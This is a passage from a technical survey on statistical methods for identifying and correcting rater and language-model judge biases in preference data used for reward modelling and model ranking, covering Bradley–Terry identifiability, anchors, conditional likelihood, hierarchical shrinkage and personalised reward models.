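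A good statistical fit does not show that comparisons are unbiased. Xing shows that a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because the fitted scores include it. Position offsets can be detected when they produce inconsistent cycles of log-odds, but a shared offset attached to the responses adds up to zero around every cycle, so it cannot be detected this way.

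Estimates from human labels vary in the same way. In the MultiPref dataset, 227 people compared language-model responses. Ferrara and colleagues estimated the annotators' shared preference for longer answers at 0.99 in log-odds when they counted every win of the longer response as bias. When they estimated it while training a language model on the same labels, they got about 0.8 with a small model and 0.7 with a larger one. Optimisation may explain part of the difference, but the labels alone could not have determined a single figure.

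The undetermined constant strongly affects the trained model. At DPO's optimum, moving an amount c from the bias into the reward multiplies by exp(c/β) the model's odds of producing a response with the attribute rather than the same response without it. With c = 0.5 and a drift penalty of β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. Ferrara and colleagues fix the constant by convention, either keeping the rate at which the model used the attribute before training or choosing a target rate, such as one half. They call this choice normative.

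Xing identifies a further ambiguity, in the strength of preferences. He models the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ, where η is a default tendency, β here measures attention, and Δ is the reward gap a careful evaluator would see. If η = 0, a gap of 2 that raters barely notice (β = 0.1) produces the same 55–45 split as a gap of 0.2 that they see clearly (β = 1). Developers might therefore read the split as near-indifference when one response has a serious but well-hidden flaw. Response times can help, since Xing found that they carry information about the size of the gap that single labels lack.

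### A proof about debiased judges

Developers who use language models as judges often try to subtract the judges' bias. They add a term for length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, fit it together with the quality scores, and report the scores as debiased. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contribute nothing to this separation. Their model gives the log-odds that a judge prefers item a, shown first, to item b:

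θ_a - θ_b + c(x_a - x_b) + κ

Here θ is an item's quality, x is an observable feature such as length, c is the judge's preference for that feature and κ is the position offset. Choose any number δ, replace each θ_i with θ_i + δx_i, and replace c with c - δ. The log-odds become

(θ_a + δx_a) - (θ_b + δx_b) + (c - δ)(x_a - x_b) + κ

The terms with δ cancel, leaving the original expression. This is the shift from r to b_u with f(y) = δx. Comparisons can identify only the apparent quality θ_i + cx_i (up to a constant) and the position offset.

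The proof depends on each item having its own unrestricted quality score. If a model's designer prevents quality from depending on length, the model will produce a definite value of c, but only because of that restriction. A reward model that reads the full text can treat length as part of quality.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues also checked the result on real judgements. They built 48 pools of 16 to 80 answers about the Moon, each a list of true and false statements, and had four open-weight language models compare every pair in both orders. For each pool they set c to nine values spanning two units, refitted everything else each time, and measured how well the statistical model fit the verdicts. The log-likelihood changed by 0.0000 in all 48 pools, even though the largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

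An earlier version of the test seemed to show that some values of c fit the data better than others. That version changed c without refitting the quality scores, so the scores could not compensate for the change.

### How the prior picks an answer

Software still prints a number for c, because the usual Bayesian fit adds a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before any data arrive. Xu, Zeng and colleagues give the quality scores normal priors with mean zero and precision λ (the inverse of the variance), and c a normal prior with variance τ². Among all the equally good fits, the prior selects

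c = λN Cov(φ, x) / [λN Var(x) + 1/τ²]

where N is the number of items and φ is their apparent quality. In their standard setting, N is 30, λ is 1, 1/τ² is 0.1, and half the items are wordy versions with x = 1. The formula then gives c as 99% of the difference in average apparent quality between wordy and terse items. If wordy answers appear better by 1.5, the fit attributes 1.48 to bias, whether or not they really are better.

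The prior favours this answer because it penalises one large coefficient less than a systematic difference across 30 quality scores. This amounts to assuming that true quality is unrelated to length. In the three-rater example, similar priors would attribute nearly all of the 0.5 to bias. Learning τ from the data does not help, because the model fits the comparisons equally well for any value of c.

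The assumption sometimes holds. In the main experiment, Xu, Zeng and colleagues added wordy but empty clauses to half the answers, independently of accuracy, and measured what share of the five best answers each method found. For five judges that favoured wordiness but could still recognise quality, the correction raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 50% to 82%. Only two of the five judges had enough pools for a significance test, and the improvement was significant for both. A simpler method that removes the part of the scores predictable from length did equally well. The correction did not improve results for most of the stronger judges, and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly favoured brevity, the share fell from 93% to 87%.

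Correction works less well as the correlation between length and true quality rises. In simulations, it began to do harm at correlations between 0.22 and 0.60. This threshold was higher when the judge's bias was stronger, because there was more error to remove, and it hardly depended on the priors. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries for which people's scores rise with length, the share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43% with correction. On Nectar, where GPT-4 supplied the reference rankings, the share fell from 58% to 52%.

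Xu, Zeng and colleagues contrast these losses with a success on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs whose worse answer is superficially attractive. On one such subset, correcting for length and format raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the reference labels from 58% to 86%. They acknowledge that this correction was learned from reference labels. The result therefore shows that the judge had a harmful length preference, but not that comparisons alone could have revealed it. The losses also need careful interpretation, because Nectar's GPT-4 rankings reward detail, and a correction that removed a real bias could still score worse against them.

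### Anchors

Information from outside the comparisons can determine the constant. In the three-rater example, a trusted source might establish that y2 is better than the longer y1. If w is the true weight on length, the reward gap is 2w - 0.6, and y2 can be better only if w is below 0.3. This rules out the account in which length is worth 0.5. Outside judgments about pairs with other combinations of length and quality would narrow the range further.

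Xu, Zeng and colleagues use anchors, a set of trusted labels, for the coarser decision of whether to apply the length correction at all. They apply it only if the corrected model agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected model does. With five anchors, this rule wrongly applied the correction twice in 6,000 trials. With ten or more it never did, although with only 60 independent pools the true rate per pool could still be as high as 6%. Because the rule is strict, it also missed many cases where correction would have helped, applying it in only 22% of them with five anchors and 59% with 40.

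The anchors must also come from someone who lacks the bias. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared level from a few judgements by annotators known to be unbiased, but such people are hard to find when nearly everyone likes longer answers. Expert labels can also be noisy, as those from Stiennon and colleagues' researchers were.

### The same content in two styles

The second remedy needs no trusted labels. Developers render the same content twice, once tersely and once with empty elaboration, and give both versions the same quality score. When a judge compares the two versions, quality cancels and the log-odds become

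c(x_wordy - x_terse) + κ

Showing the pair in both orders separates κ from c. If the log-odds of choosing the wordy version average 1 over the two orders, which corresponds to choosing it 73% of the time, then c is 1.

The 48 pools already contained such pairs, so Xu, Zeng and colleagues could reanalyse the same verdicts with one quality score per content. Moving c over the same range now changed the log-likelihood by an average of 10.8 in the smallest pools and 172.7 in the largest. The data were now enough to estimate c without a prior, and more comparisons made the estimate more precise.

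The two analyses use the same verdicts and differ only in whether they assume that both versions are equally good. That assumption is easy to accept for clauses written to add nothing, but much harder to accept for headings, examples or a longer explanation, which can make an answer more useful. If a reader gains something from the longer version, the method counts that gain as bias. Rendering content in two styles therefore moves the judgement about what deserves reward to the writing of the two versions, where other people can at least inspect it.

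*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) addresses a related problem in human-AI interaction. A user who learns more from good outcomes than from bad ones can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. Longer observation does not distinguish the two, so the method intervenes by changing the feedback the user receives.

### Which results apply to human raters

The whole proof holds for human annotators, because it does not depend on the judge being a language model. Ferrara and colleagues' result is the same, except that each annotator has a separate bias. The account of the prior also applies to any human dataset fitted with the same model.

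The measured effects do not carry over to human raters. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every test pair with equal content, and humans are unlikely to be so uniform. The point at which correction starts to do harm and the anchor rule's error rates also come from simulated or language-model judges.

Paired styles should work with people in principle, on a smaller scale. A pool of 30 answers takes 870 comparisons per judge, more than one person could make attentively in a sitting. But 50 comparisons of paired versions would estimate one rater's preference for length with a standard error of about 0.32, if the true value is near 1. The greater risk is that people notice the two texts have the same content and start judging style on purpose, so developers would need to mix such pairs with ordinary ones.

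### Human comparisons as the anchor

For language-model judges, human comparisons are the obvious anchor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use them to place a newly released model in a human ranking before any person has compared it with another model. Their method, ANCHOR, assumes that human choices between models i and j follow Bradley–Terry with scores θ_i and θ_j. For language-model judge m, the log-odds are

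c_m(θ_i - θ_j) + ψ_m(x_i) - ψ_m(x_j)

Here c_m is the judge's sensitivity to the differences people perceive, x_i describes model i's response, and ψ_m is the judge's bias towards responses of that kind.

Human comparisons of older models determine their θ scores. Given these scores, the judge's verdicts on the same models determine its sensitivity and bias, and its verdicts on the new model then determine that model's score. For this to work, the human comparisons must connect all the older models, and the response features must not be able to reproduce the score differences. The new model's responses must also resemble kinds the judge has already assessed, and the judge must treat them the same way.

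More verdicts from language-model judges cannot replace the human data. If all the human scores doubled and every judge's sensitivity to them halved, no judge's verdicts would change, so only human comparisons can determine the scale. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the new score generally has one part that shrinks with the number of human comparisons and another that shrinks with the number of judge comparisons. Once judge comparisons are plentiful, only more human comparisons can reduce the variance much further.

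ANCHOR was tested on Chatbot Arena by treating each of 20 models in turn as new, using 23,284 human comparisons and about 188,000 from language-model judges. Its typical score error was 0.18, against 0.29 for a method that pooled human and judge comparisons. It misplaced models by 0.55 ranks on average, against 0.85 for the best competitor. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the human-based score for only 14 of the 20 models, but that score is itself an estimate, and its error may account for some of the misses.

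ANCHOR takes human preference as its target, so it does not correct a bias that people share. If human voters favor longer answers, that preference becomes part of θ, and ANCHOR would treat a language-model judge that is indifferent to length as biased against long answers.

### Error or preference

Researchers disagree about whether a stable difference between raters is an error, even when they study the same feature. Ferrara and colleagues let developers declare length a bias and train a model that does not inherit it, though they grant that longer answers are sometimes better. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats preferences for concise or detailed answers as legitimate and holds that a single reward model wrongly averages them away. Both papers test their methods on 60 simulated raters in three groups of 20, each group with its own systematic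 leanings, and nothing in the structure of the data determines whether those leanings are biases or preferences.

Liu, Shi and Sun likewise treat variation between users as a signal worth studying in datasets such as PRISM, which records who gave each answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions both sides because only some answers reflect stable preferences, while people construct others during the task and give some with no preference behind them. Consistent answers don't prove that a preference exists, since annotators who kept the default left-hand button were also perfectly consistent.

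Which of these disputes still matter depends on what the reward is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure correctness, the true weight on length is a fact about the task, and the offsets are errors whether or not raters share them. Developers can look for the truth with unit tests, proofs or trusted anchors, but comparisons alone will not reveal it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this distinction for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. A tilt towards agreement is a specification failure if the reward should track correctness, but it just reflects the feedback people gave if the reward should represent the population's preferences. Correctness gives little guidance, however, when two answers are equally correct and differ only in style.

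If reward means the average valuation in a population and the raters represent that population, their shared bias is zero by definition. The reward in the three-rater example then gives length a weight of 0.5, and the shift between r and b_u is fixed. Difficult practical problems remain. Forty contractors may not represent the users, someone must decide how to put different people's valuations on one scale, and pooled choices can still reverse the average, as in the 60/40 example.

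A third target is each person's own satisfaction. The weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 then define three different rewards, none of them mistaken, and a rater's own comparisons are enough to learn that rater's reward up to shift and scale. This target does not determine what developers should do for a new user with no comparisons, or how one model should serve all three people. It also gives a confident falsehood full credit if the reader likes it.

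| Target | Weight on length in the example | What comparisons leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | unknown without outside evidence | the shared bias |
| Population average | 0.5, if the three are representative | who counts, and how to compare strength of preference |
| Each person's satisfaction | 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, separately | new users, and any compromise between people |

Developers can also choose different targets for different features. They can treat a rater's tolerance for factual mistakes as error and the same rater's preference for short answers as taste. They would then use anchors to fix f for accuracy, and the average or the individual to fix it for length. This separation fails when one feature involves both accuracy and taste, as when an answer is longer because it includes the caveat that makes it correct.

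## Estimating rater terms when fitting a reward model

When a dataset records who gave each label, developers can add terms for individual raters to the reward model and estimate them together with the rewards. The most direct method gives every rater a free parameter, such as a position offset k_u, and picks the values that make the observed choices most likely. This method needs many labels from each rater, because with only a few it distorts the estimated reward gaps as well as the offsets.

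### A free parameter for every rater

Suppose 1,000 raters each judge two pairs, each with one response from a new system and one from an old system. The new system's response comes first in one pair and second in the other, and it is better by D = 0.5 both times. The noise is logistic. No rater has a position offset, but the developers do not know this and fit one for each rater. A rater picks the new response 62% of the time, so about 387 raters pick it twice and 143 pick the old response twice. The other 470 pick one of each, so they pick the same position twice.

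For the 470 raters who picked the first position twice, the likelihood keeps rising as k_u grows, so the best estimate of k_u is infinite. An infinite offset fits both choices perfectly whatever D is, so these raters have no influence on the estimated gap. For each of the remaining 530 raters, the best estimate of k_u is zero. They chose the new response 73% of the time. The logistic function gives 73% at a gap of 1, so the estimated gap is twice the true value.

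The raters who drop out contradicted themselves about the two systems. Those who remain are unusually consistent, and the fit treats their 73% as the accuracy of an ordinary choice. Adding raters does not help, because each one adds a parameter and only two labels. The same doubling affects any coefficient, such as the weight on length, in a logistic model with one free term and two labels per rater.

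Neyman and Scott described this incidental-parameter problem in 1948. Incidental parameters are ones that the analyst is not interested in but whose number grows with the sample. *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* (2017) derives a rule of thumb that the resulting bias is of the order of the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. With one parameter per rater and m labels from each rater, the bias is of order 1/m. In the example, the estimated gap falls to about 0.67 with four comparisons per rater and about 0.56 with ten. It does not converge to the true value while m stays fixed, as *Orthogonal Moments in Likelihood Models* (2026) notes for the logistic model in general.

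Whether this matters depends on how many comparisons each rater judges. If forty contractors each judge thousands of pairs, there are only 40 position offsets to estimate. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) finds no incidental-parameter problem in grouped data of this sort, so ordinary logistic regression with a free term for each rater is an option. A platform like Arena, with fewer than three votes per user, is close to the worst case. Numerical scores are easier to handle in either setting because, in a linear model, subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores removes the offset.

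### Removing the offset by conditioning

Choices cannot be centred in this way, but a conditional likelihood serves a similar purpose. It takes as given the number of times a rater picked the first position, and uses only which comparisons those were. In the logistic model this count is a sufficient statistic for the offset k_u, as *Identification and Estimation of Average Causal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (2021) explains. Given the count, knowing which comparisons those were tells us nothing more about k_u.

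The 530 raters in the example picked the first position exactly once. Given that, a rater either chose the new response twice or the old response twice, and the probability of the former is

exp(k_u + D) / [exp(k_u + D) + exp(k_u - D)] = 1 / (1 + exp(-2D))

The offset cancels. Setting the formula equal to 387/530 gives 2D = 1, so D is 0.5, the correct value. With more comparisons, the denominator sums one term for each way the rater could have made the same number of first-position choices. If the rater chose the first position in five of ten comparisons, there are 252 terms.

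Andersen proved in 1970 that the conditional estimate converges to the true value as the number of raters grows, even if each rater gives only two labels. But in a finite sample, the estimate may not exist. If all 530 raters had chosen the new response twice, the best estimate of D would be infinite. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) constructs a dataset for which the standard command in Stata, a statistics package, stops after some iterations and returns spurious numbers.

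Conditioning also gives no estimates of the raters' offsets. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) splits the log-likelihood of a related model into a part that does not involve the individual effects and a part that contains all the sample's information about them. The conditional method maximises the first part and discards the second. A developer who wants to know which raters lean towards the first position has to estimate the offsets separately.

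The method also depends on logistic noise. Thurstone's model has no equivalent count, so analysts who use it have to correct the bias approximately. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016) provides such corrections for data with moderately large numbers of both individuals and observations per individual.

Conditioning works less well for item-specific offsets than for position offsets. If every rater has a private weight on length, the sufficient statistic is the sum of the length differences over the comparisons in which the rater picked the first response. Word counts vary so much that usually no other set of choices gives the same sum. The conditional probability of the observed choices is then 1 whatever the rewards are, so conditioning leaves no information about the rewards. A yes-or-no feature such as Markdown formatting avoids this problem because many sets of choices give the same total,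 but conditioning on that total also removes the weight that the reward itself gives to Markdown.

### Shrinking each rater towards the average

A hierarchical model treats the rater offsets as draws from one distribution, usually a normal one, and estimates that distribution's spread s_b from all the raters together. Each rater's estimated offset then falls between the value that best fits that rater's own labels and the average offset.

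With numerical scores, the compromise has a simple form. Suppose a rater scores m pairs on which the same offset B_u applies, and the rest of the data have already fixed the reward gaps. The average amount by which the scores depart from those gaps equals B_u plus noise with variance s_e²/m. The best estimate of B_u is that average multiplied by

m / (m + s_e²/s_b²)

The table gives this multiplier when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

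| Labels from the rater | Large offsets (s_b = 1) | Small offsets (s_b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 75% | 11% |
| 10 | 91% | 29% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

If a rater's first three scores average 0.8 too high, the rater's estimated offset is 0.6 when raters' offsets are typically large, but only 0.09 when they are typically small, because the 0.8 is then much more likely to be noise.

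Shrinkage matters most when offsets are small and labels are few. With ten labels per rater and s_b = 0.2, the unshrunk average has a mean squared error of 0.1, while assuming every offset is zero gives 0.04. At this s_b, fitting a free offset for each rater is worse than ignoring rater offsets until each rater has given more than 25 labels. The shrunk estimate has an error of 0.029 with ten labels, and if the two variances are known, it has a lower error than both alternatives at every m.

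Choices carry less information than scores. On the log-odds scale, a choice between two equally attractive responses gives about as much information as a score with a noise variance of 4. Ten such choices give a multiplier of 10/14, or 71%, when s_b is 1. If the rater would pick the same response 95% of the time, the equivalent variance rises to 21, so easy pairs add very little to estimates of bias.

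Hierarchical models also avoid doubling the reward gap, because they average the likelihood over the whole distribution of offsets instead of giving each rater the offset that best fits their choices. In the two-comparison example, 470 raters pick the same position twice, which is the number expected with no position offsets, so the fitted spread of the offsets is zero and the estimated gap is 0.5.

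The price is an assumption about how raters meet their pairs. The usual hierarchical model requires a rater's offset to be unrelated to the comparisons that rater sees, which random assignment ensures. Where users write their own prompts, people who like long answers may also ask questions that need long answers, and the model may then confuse taste with quality. Conditional likelihood does not need this assumption. (The sparse HodgeRank fit for position offsets is another compromise, which sets most raters' terms to exactly zero.)

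### PEBS: shrinkage applied to ratings

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies hierarchical shrinkage to a reward model after training. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and "empirical Bayes" means that the spread of the rater terms comes from the data. The method assumes that rater j gives response i a rating of

s_ji = α_j r̂_i + β_j + noise

where r̂_i is the reward model's score. The slope α_j describes how far the rater's ratings move when the score rises by one, and β_j is the rater's additive offset. The steps are as follows:

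1. Train one reward model on everyone's comparisons and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the ratings from the model's scores.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes vary, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. If the result is negative, use zero. Do the same for the offsets.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the population averages. The weight on the rater's own value is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the sampling variance.

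Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, which contains ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and a stable identifier for each person. The test included 1,394 people, who each gave 6 to 144 ratings. The error in the table is the root mean squared error on ratings held out from the fit.

| Method | Error (points out of 100) | Compared with one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model scores, no calibration | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
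| One line for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| A separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.02% lower |
| PEBS | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

Nearly all of this gain comes from the additive offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offsets help even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores so that they contain no information, because knowing that some people habitually give high ratings is enough. The fitted offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 23.5 for the remaining noise. With these figures, the shrinkage formula gives a multiplier of 56% for someone with six ratings and 97% for someone with 144.

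The gain shrinks in harder tests, to 7.55% when predicting each person's later ratings from their earlier ones and to 5.88% when predicting a whole conversation left out of the fit. Habits within a conversation therefore account for some of the original gain, but a clear improvement remains.

PEBS calibrates ratings without changing which response wins. The offset β_j is the constant offset c_u, which cancels when one person compares two responses, and multiplying both scores by the same positive slope keeps their order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% before and after calibration. Log-loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the median change was close to zero. The slopes must be responsible for this fall, because offsets cancel from the difference between two of one rater's calibrated scores. Raj instead attributes it to a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

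Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel PRISM's comparisons and trained new language models on the result. Their accuracy on unseen users' pairs rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The correction almost never changes the order of two responses, so the gain may come mainly from replacing human labels with labels from the reward model. On MultiPref, where people state preferences on a five-point scale, a formula for the benefit of PEBS predicted a gain of 18%, but the observed gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the gap to the formula's assumption that ratings are normally distributed.

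### A few weights for each rater

To change which response a rater is predicted to prefer, the rater's term has to vary with the response. In the weighted-sum form that Liu, Shi and Sun use, the reward is η · φ(y), where φ(y) is the list of features that the language model extracts. Giving rater u a separate list of weights η_u adds an item-specific offset:

b_u(y) = (η_u - η) · φ(y)

A 7-billion-parameter Llama model supplies 4,096 features, and 50 comparisons from one person are too few to estimate a weight for each. Personalised reward models therefore learn a limited set of directions from everyone's data and estimate only how much each person cares about each direction.

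Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, find the directions without training a new network. They take about 550,000 comparisons and subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and each direction serves as a small reward model. For a new user with a few labelled comparisons, they compute the loss L_i of every direction on those comparisons and give direction i the weight

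exp(-L_i) / [exp(-L_1) + exp(-L_2) + ...]

This rule is quick but conservative. L_i is an average over the user's comparisons, so adding comparisons does not make the weights more concentrated. A direction with a loss of 0.3 gets only about 1.5 times the weight of one that predicts at chance, which has a loss of 0.69. Shrinkage, by contrast, gives more weight to a user's own data as the data accumulate.

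Some of the directions match recognisable tastes. With a reward model built on the small Gemma-2B, an ordinary single reward predicted 51% of preferences correctly on the user-friendliness part of the RPR dataset and 69% on the humour part. The best of the top 100 directions reached 80% and 96%. Choosing the best direction after seeing the test results inflates these figures, but not enough to explain them. With about 80 test examples, the best of 100 directions would score around 64% if they all performed at chance.

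Luo and colleagues also report that their weighted combinations beat the single reward and earlier ensemble methods when adapting to a user's preferences. The "users" in these tests are criteria such as humour and scientific rigour, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments. Real people probably differ less from one another than these "users" do.

There is less evidence from identified people, and it shows smaller effects. Raj compares PEBS with P-GenRM, a personalised reward model from 2026 that sorts users into learned prototypes and fits a line for each prototype. In the test that leaves out a whole conversation, P-GenRM reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.13%, compared with 5.88% for PEBS and 4.70% for shrunken offsets alone. Richer rater terms therefore improve predictions more than correcting for leniency alone, but they require extra computation for each user.

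Raj also cites results that give reasons for caution. On a 2026 benchmark of individual users' preferences, the best reward models reached 75.9% accuracy. A 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between personalised reward models' accuracy on pairs and the accuracy of the language models they steered. A reward model that predicts a person's choices better may not lead to answers the person likes better.

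### Sensitivity instead of an offset

Another family of models describes raters by how sharply they discriminate. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, rank language models from the verdicts of several judges, which are themselves language models. Judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(-γ_k(s_i - s_j)))

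where s is a model's quality and γ_k, which must be positive, is the judge's sensitivity. With a quality gap of 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks the better model 88% of the time, one with γ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with γ near zero tosses a coin. The method estimates all the qualities and sensitivities together by maximum likelihood. It needs judges who compare the same models many times, and it fixes the scale by making the sensitivities multiply to 1.

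A sensitivity multiplies the reward gap, whereas an offset is added to it, so sensitivity describes a careless judge well. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues where judges differed only in sensitivity, the confidence intervals of a plain Bradley–Terry fit narrowed around a biased estimate as comparisons accumulated. The 95% intervals from the model with sensitivities kept close to 95% coverage.

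It poorly describes a rater with a consistent bias. Suppose Carla overvalues every long answer by 2 and has logistic noise. In half of her pairs, one answer is short and the other is long, and the short one is better by 1. Her personal gap is 1 - 2 = -1, so she picks the better answer 27% of the time. In the other half, the answers are equally long and one is better by 1, so she picks the better one 73% of the time.

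A sensitivity model has to predict the same accuracy for both halves, because the reward gap is 1 throughout. Carla is right 50% of the time overall, so the best-fitting γ approaches zero and her labels lose all influence. This is safer than trusting her on length, but it also discards her sound judgements of equally long answers. An additive weight on length reproduces both accuracies, 27% and 73%, exactly. If other raters or anchors have established the size of her length bias, even her wrong choices become useful, since log-odds of -1 and an offset of -2 imply a reward gap of 1.

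No positive γ can account for Carla's preference for long answers. If she judged only pairs in which length differs, a positive γ could lower the model's prediction to 50% but not to the observed 27%. A negative γ would fit those pairs, and CrowdBT, an older method, can also treat a worker's labels as mostly reversed. But both approaches apply the reversal to all her labels, including those for equally long answers, which she mostly gets right.

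The outcome is worse when most raters share the bias. If two of three raters favor long answers, as Carla does, and the answers in every pair differ in length, the likelihood is highest when the longer answers get the higher scores. The accurate rater then looks unreliable and receives a sensitivity near zero. Xu, Tan and colleagues therefore warn that γ measures agreement with the model's learned ranking, not correctness.

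### Sensitivity and offsets together

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, put both kinds of term in one model. The value that judge k places on item i is

γ_k μ_i + U_k · V_i

μ_i is the item's consensus score, V_i is a short list of the item's hidden characteristics, and U_k is the judge's list of weights on them. The second term is an item-specific offset built from a few shared directions, as in the personalised reward models, but this method learns the characteristics from the judges' disagreements. To make the parts identifiable, Yu and colleagues require the characteristics to be uncorrelated with the consensus score and the judges' weights to average zero, so any bias the judges share ends up in μ.

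In one example, a coding expert and two generalists judge three answers to a coding question. The first answer is correct but terse, the second is polished but has a fatal bug, and the third is incomplete. The expert values them at 1, 0.5 and -1.5, while the generalists each value them at -0.5, 1.25 and -0.75. All three judges are equally sensitive to the consensus, so the expert's disagreement lies entirely in the offsets. In a pooled model, the correct answer beats the buggy one only 31% of the time. The combined model preserves the expert's ranking, but its consensus score still puts the buggy answer first. To rank the correct answer first, someone has to decide that the expert's opinion should count for more.

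The table compares the two kinds of term directly on real data. It shows how often each method correctly predicted held-out verdicts in four sets of comparisons.

| Dataset | Pooled model | With sensitivities | With sensitivities and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| In-house judgements | 61% | 61% | 62% |

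Sensitivities alone added at most one percentage point. Offsets added six to eight points in three of the datasets, which suggests that the judges differed more in what they liked than in how carefully they judged. At least some of these judges were language models, so the gains may not be the same size for people.

An offset for each judge gives limited protection against a biased judge that supplies much of the data. Yu and colleagues also added a judge that consistently favoured one group of candidates and supplied about half of all comparisons. Even with the combined model, the rank correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and 0.23 on MT-Bench, though it stayed at 0.62 on UltraFeedback. On the in-house data, every method produced a negative correlation.

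### A rationality weight for each label

Reinforcement-learning researchers often call the sensitivity parameter "rationality" and write it as β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, vary it from one label to the next instead of from one rater to the next. A language model reads the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D_f that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The label's rationality is

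β = 1 / (1 + exp(-k(θ - D_f)))

where θ is the suspicion level at which β equals 0.5, and k sets how steeply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a label with D_f = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D_f = 0.8 gets 0.05. The method does not need to know who gave each label.

Every β is positive, so no label counts against the answer it favours. The learned reward can still go against the majority, because the two sides of a disagreement receive different weights. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the sound answer, the fitted gap favours the sound answer whenever its label has more than three times the β of each of the others. A single sensitivity per rater cannot overturn the majority when the labels all come from one rater, who chooses the biased answer three times out of four. The language model in effect acts as an anchor, because it supplies the direction of the correction.

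Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger test set, a language model gave the unbiased answer 1.8% of the time after training with a fixed β and 67.6% after training with a varying β, compared with 42.4% before either. The improvement over a fixed β exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the detector identified with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for the four kinds on which the detector's accuracy was near chance.

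The correction therefore depends on the detector's accuracy. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to flip the detector's outputs where they were systematically backwards, and they chose θ and k by accuracy on questions with known answers. Their labels also contain one clearly wrong option per question, which makes bias easier to detect. A preference for longer answers would be harder to handle, since a detector that also favors length would not flag it.

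### New users and a single model for everyone

After fitting, developers must choose which reward to use. The deployed reward leaves out position offsets, because they describe the rating screen and not the quality of a response. A hierarchical model gives someone with no labels the population reward, since the multiplier m/(m + s_e²/s_b²) is zero at m = 0. Raj found that PEBS predicts ratings better than a single line for everyone once a person has given five ratings, but worse at around three, and recommends waiting until the fifth. Without shrinkage, a separate line for each person needed 20 ratings to match the single line.

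Demographic information is not enough to estimate rater terms. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained the raters' slopes and offsets on PRISM. Only gender had a statistically reliable link with the offsets, and it accounted for less than 2% of their variance.

The population reward can be an average over labels or an average over people. Suppose one rater gives 900 scores and puts a weight of 0.8 on length, while nine others give a total of 100 scores and each put a weight of 0.2 on it. A pooled fit gives length a weight of about 0.74, while a plain average over the ten people gives 0.26. Rater terms make an equal average over people possible but do not guarantee it. PEBS weights raters by the precision of their estimates when it computes the average slope, so prolific raters still count for more. Both kinds of average keep any bias the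 raters share.

To accurately predict the probability of a new person's choice, rather than just rank the responses, a developer should average over the distribution of offsets. In the earlier example with D = 1, setting the new person's offset to zero gives 84%, but the correct probability for a randomly chosen person is 76%.

For returning users, shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average but less accurate for some raters. In Raj's analysis, it improved estimates for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%. It moves estimates furthest toward the average for people who have given few ratings and have unusual habits. If those people come mainly from underrepresented groups, the model will describe those groups as more typical than they are. Raj recommends checking such raters separately when decisions depend on them.

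## Evidence of stable differences between annotators in preference datasets

A persistent offset makes a rater agree with their own earlier judgements more often than with other raters' judgements of the same pairs. Suppose two responses are equally good, and offsets and noise both have a standard deviation of 1. A rater with net offset B_u picks y1 with probability p = Φ(B_u). Because offsets and noise have the same normal distribution, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two judgements by this rater match with probability p² + (1-p)², which averages 67% across raters. Two different raters have independent offsets, so their judgements match 50% of the time.

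For equally good responses and any other spread, the expected self-agreement is

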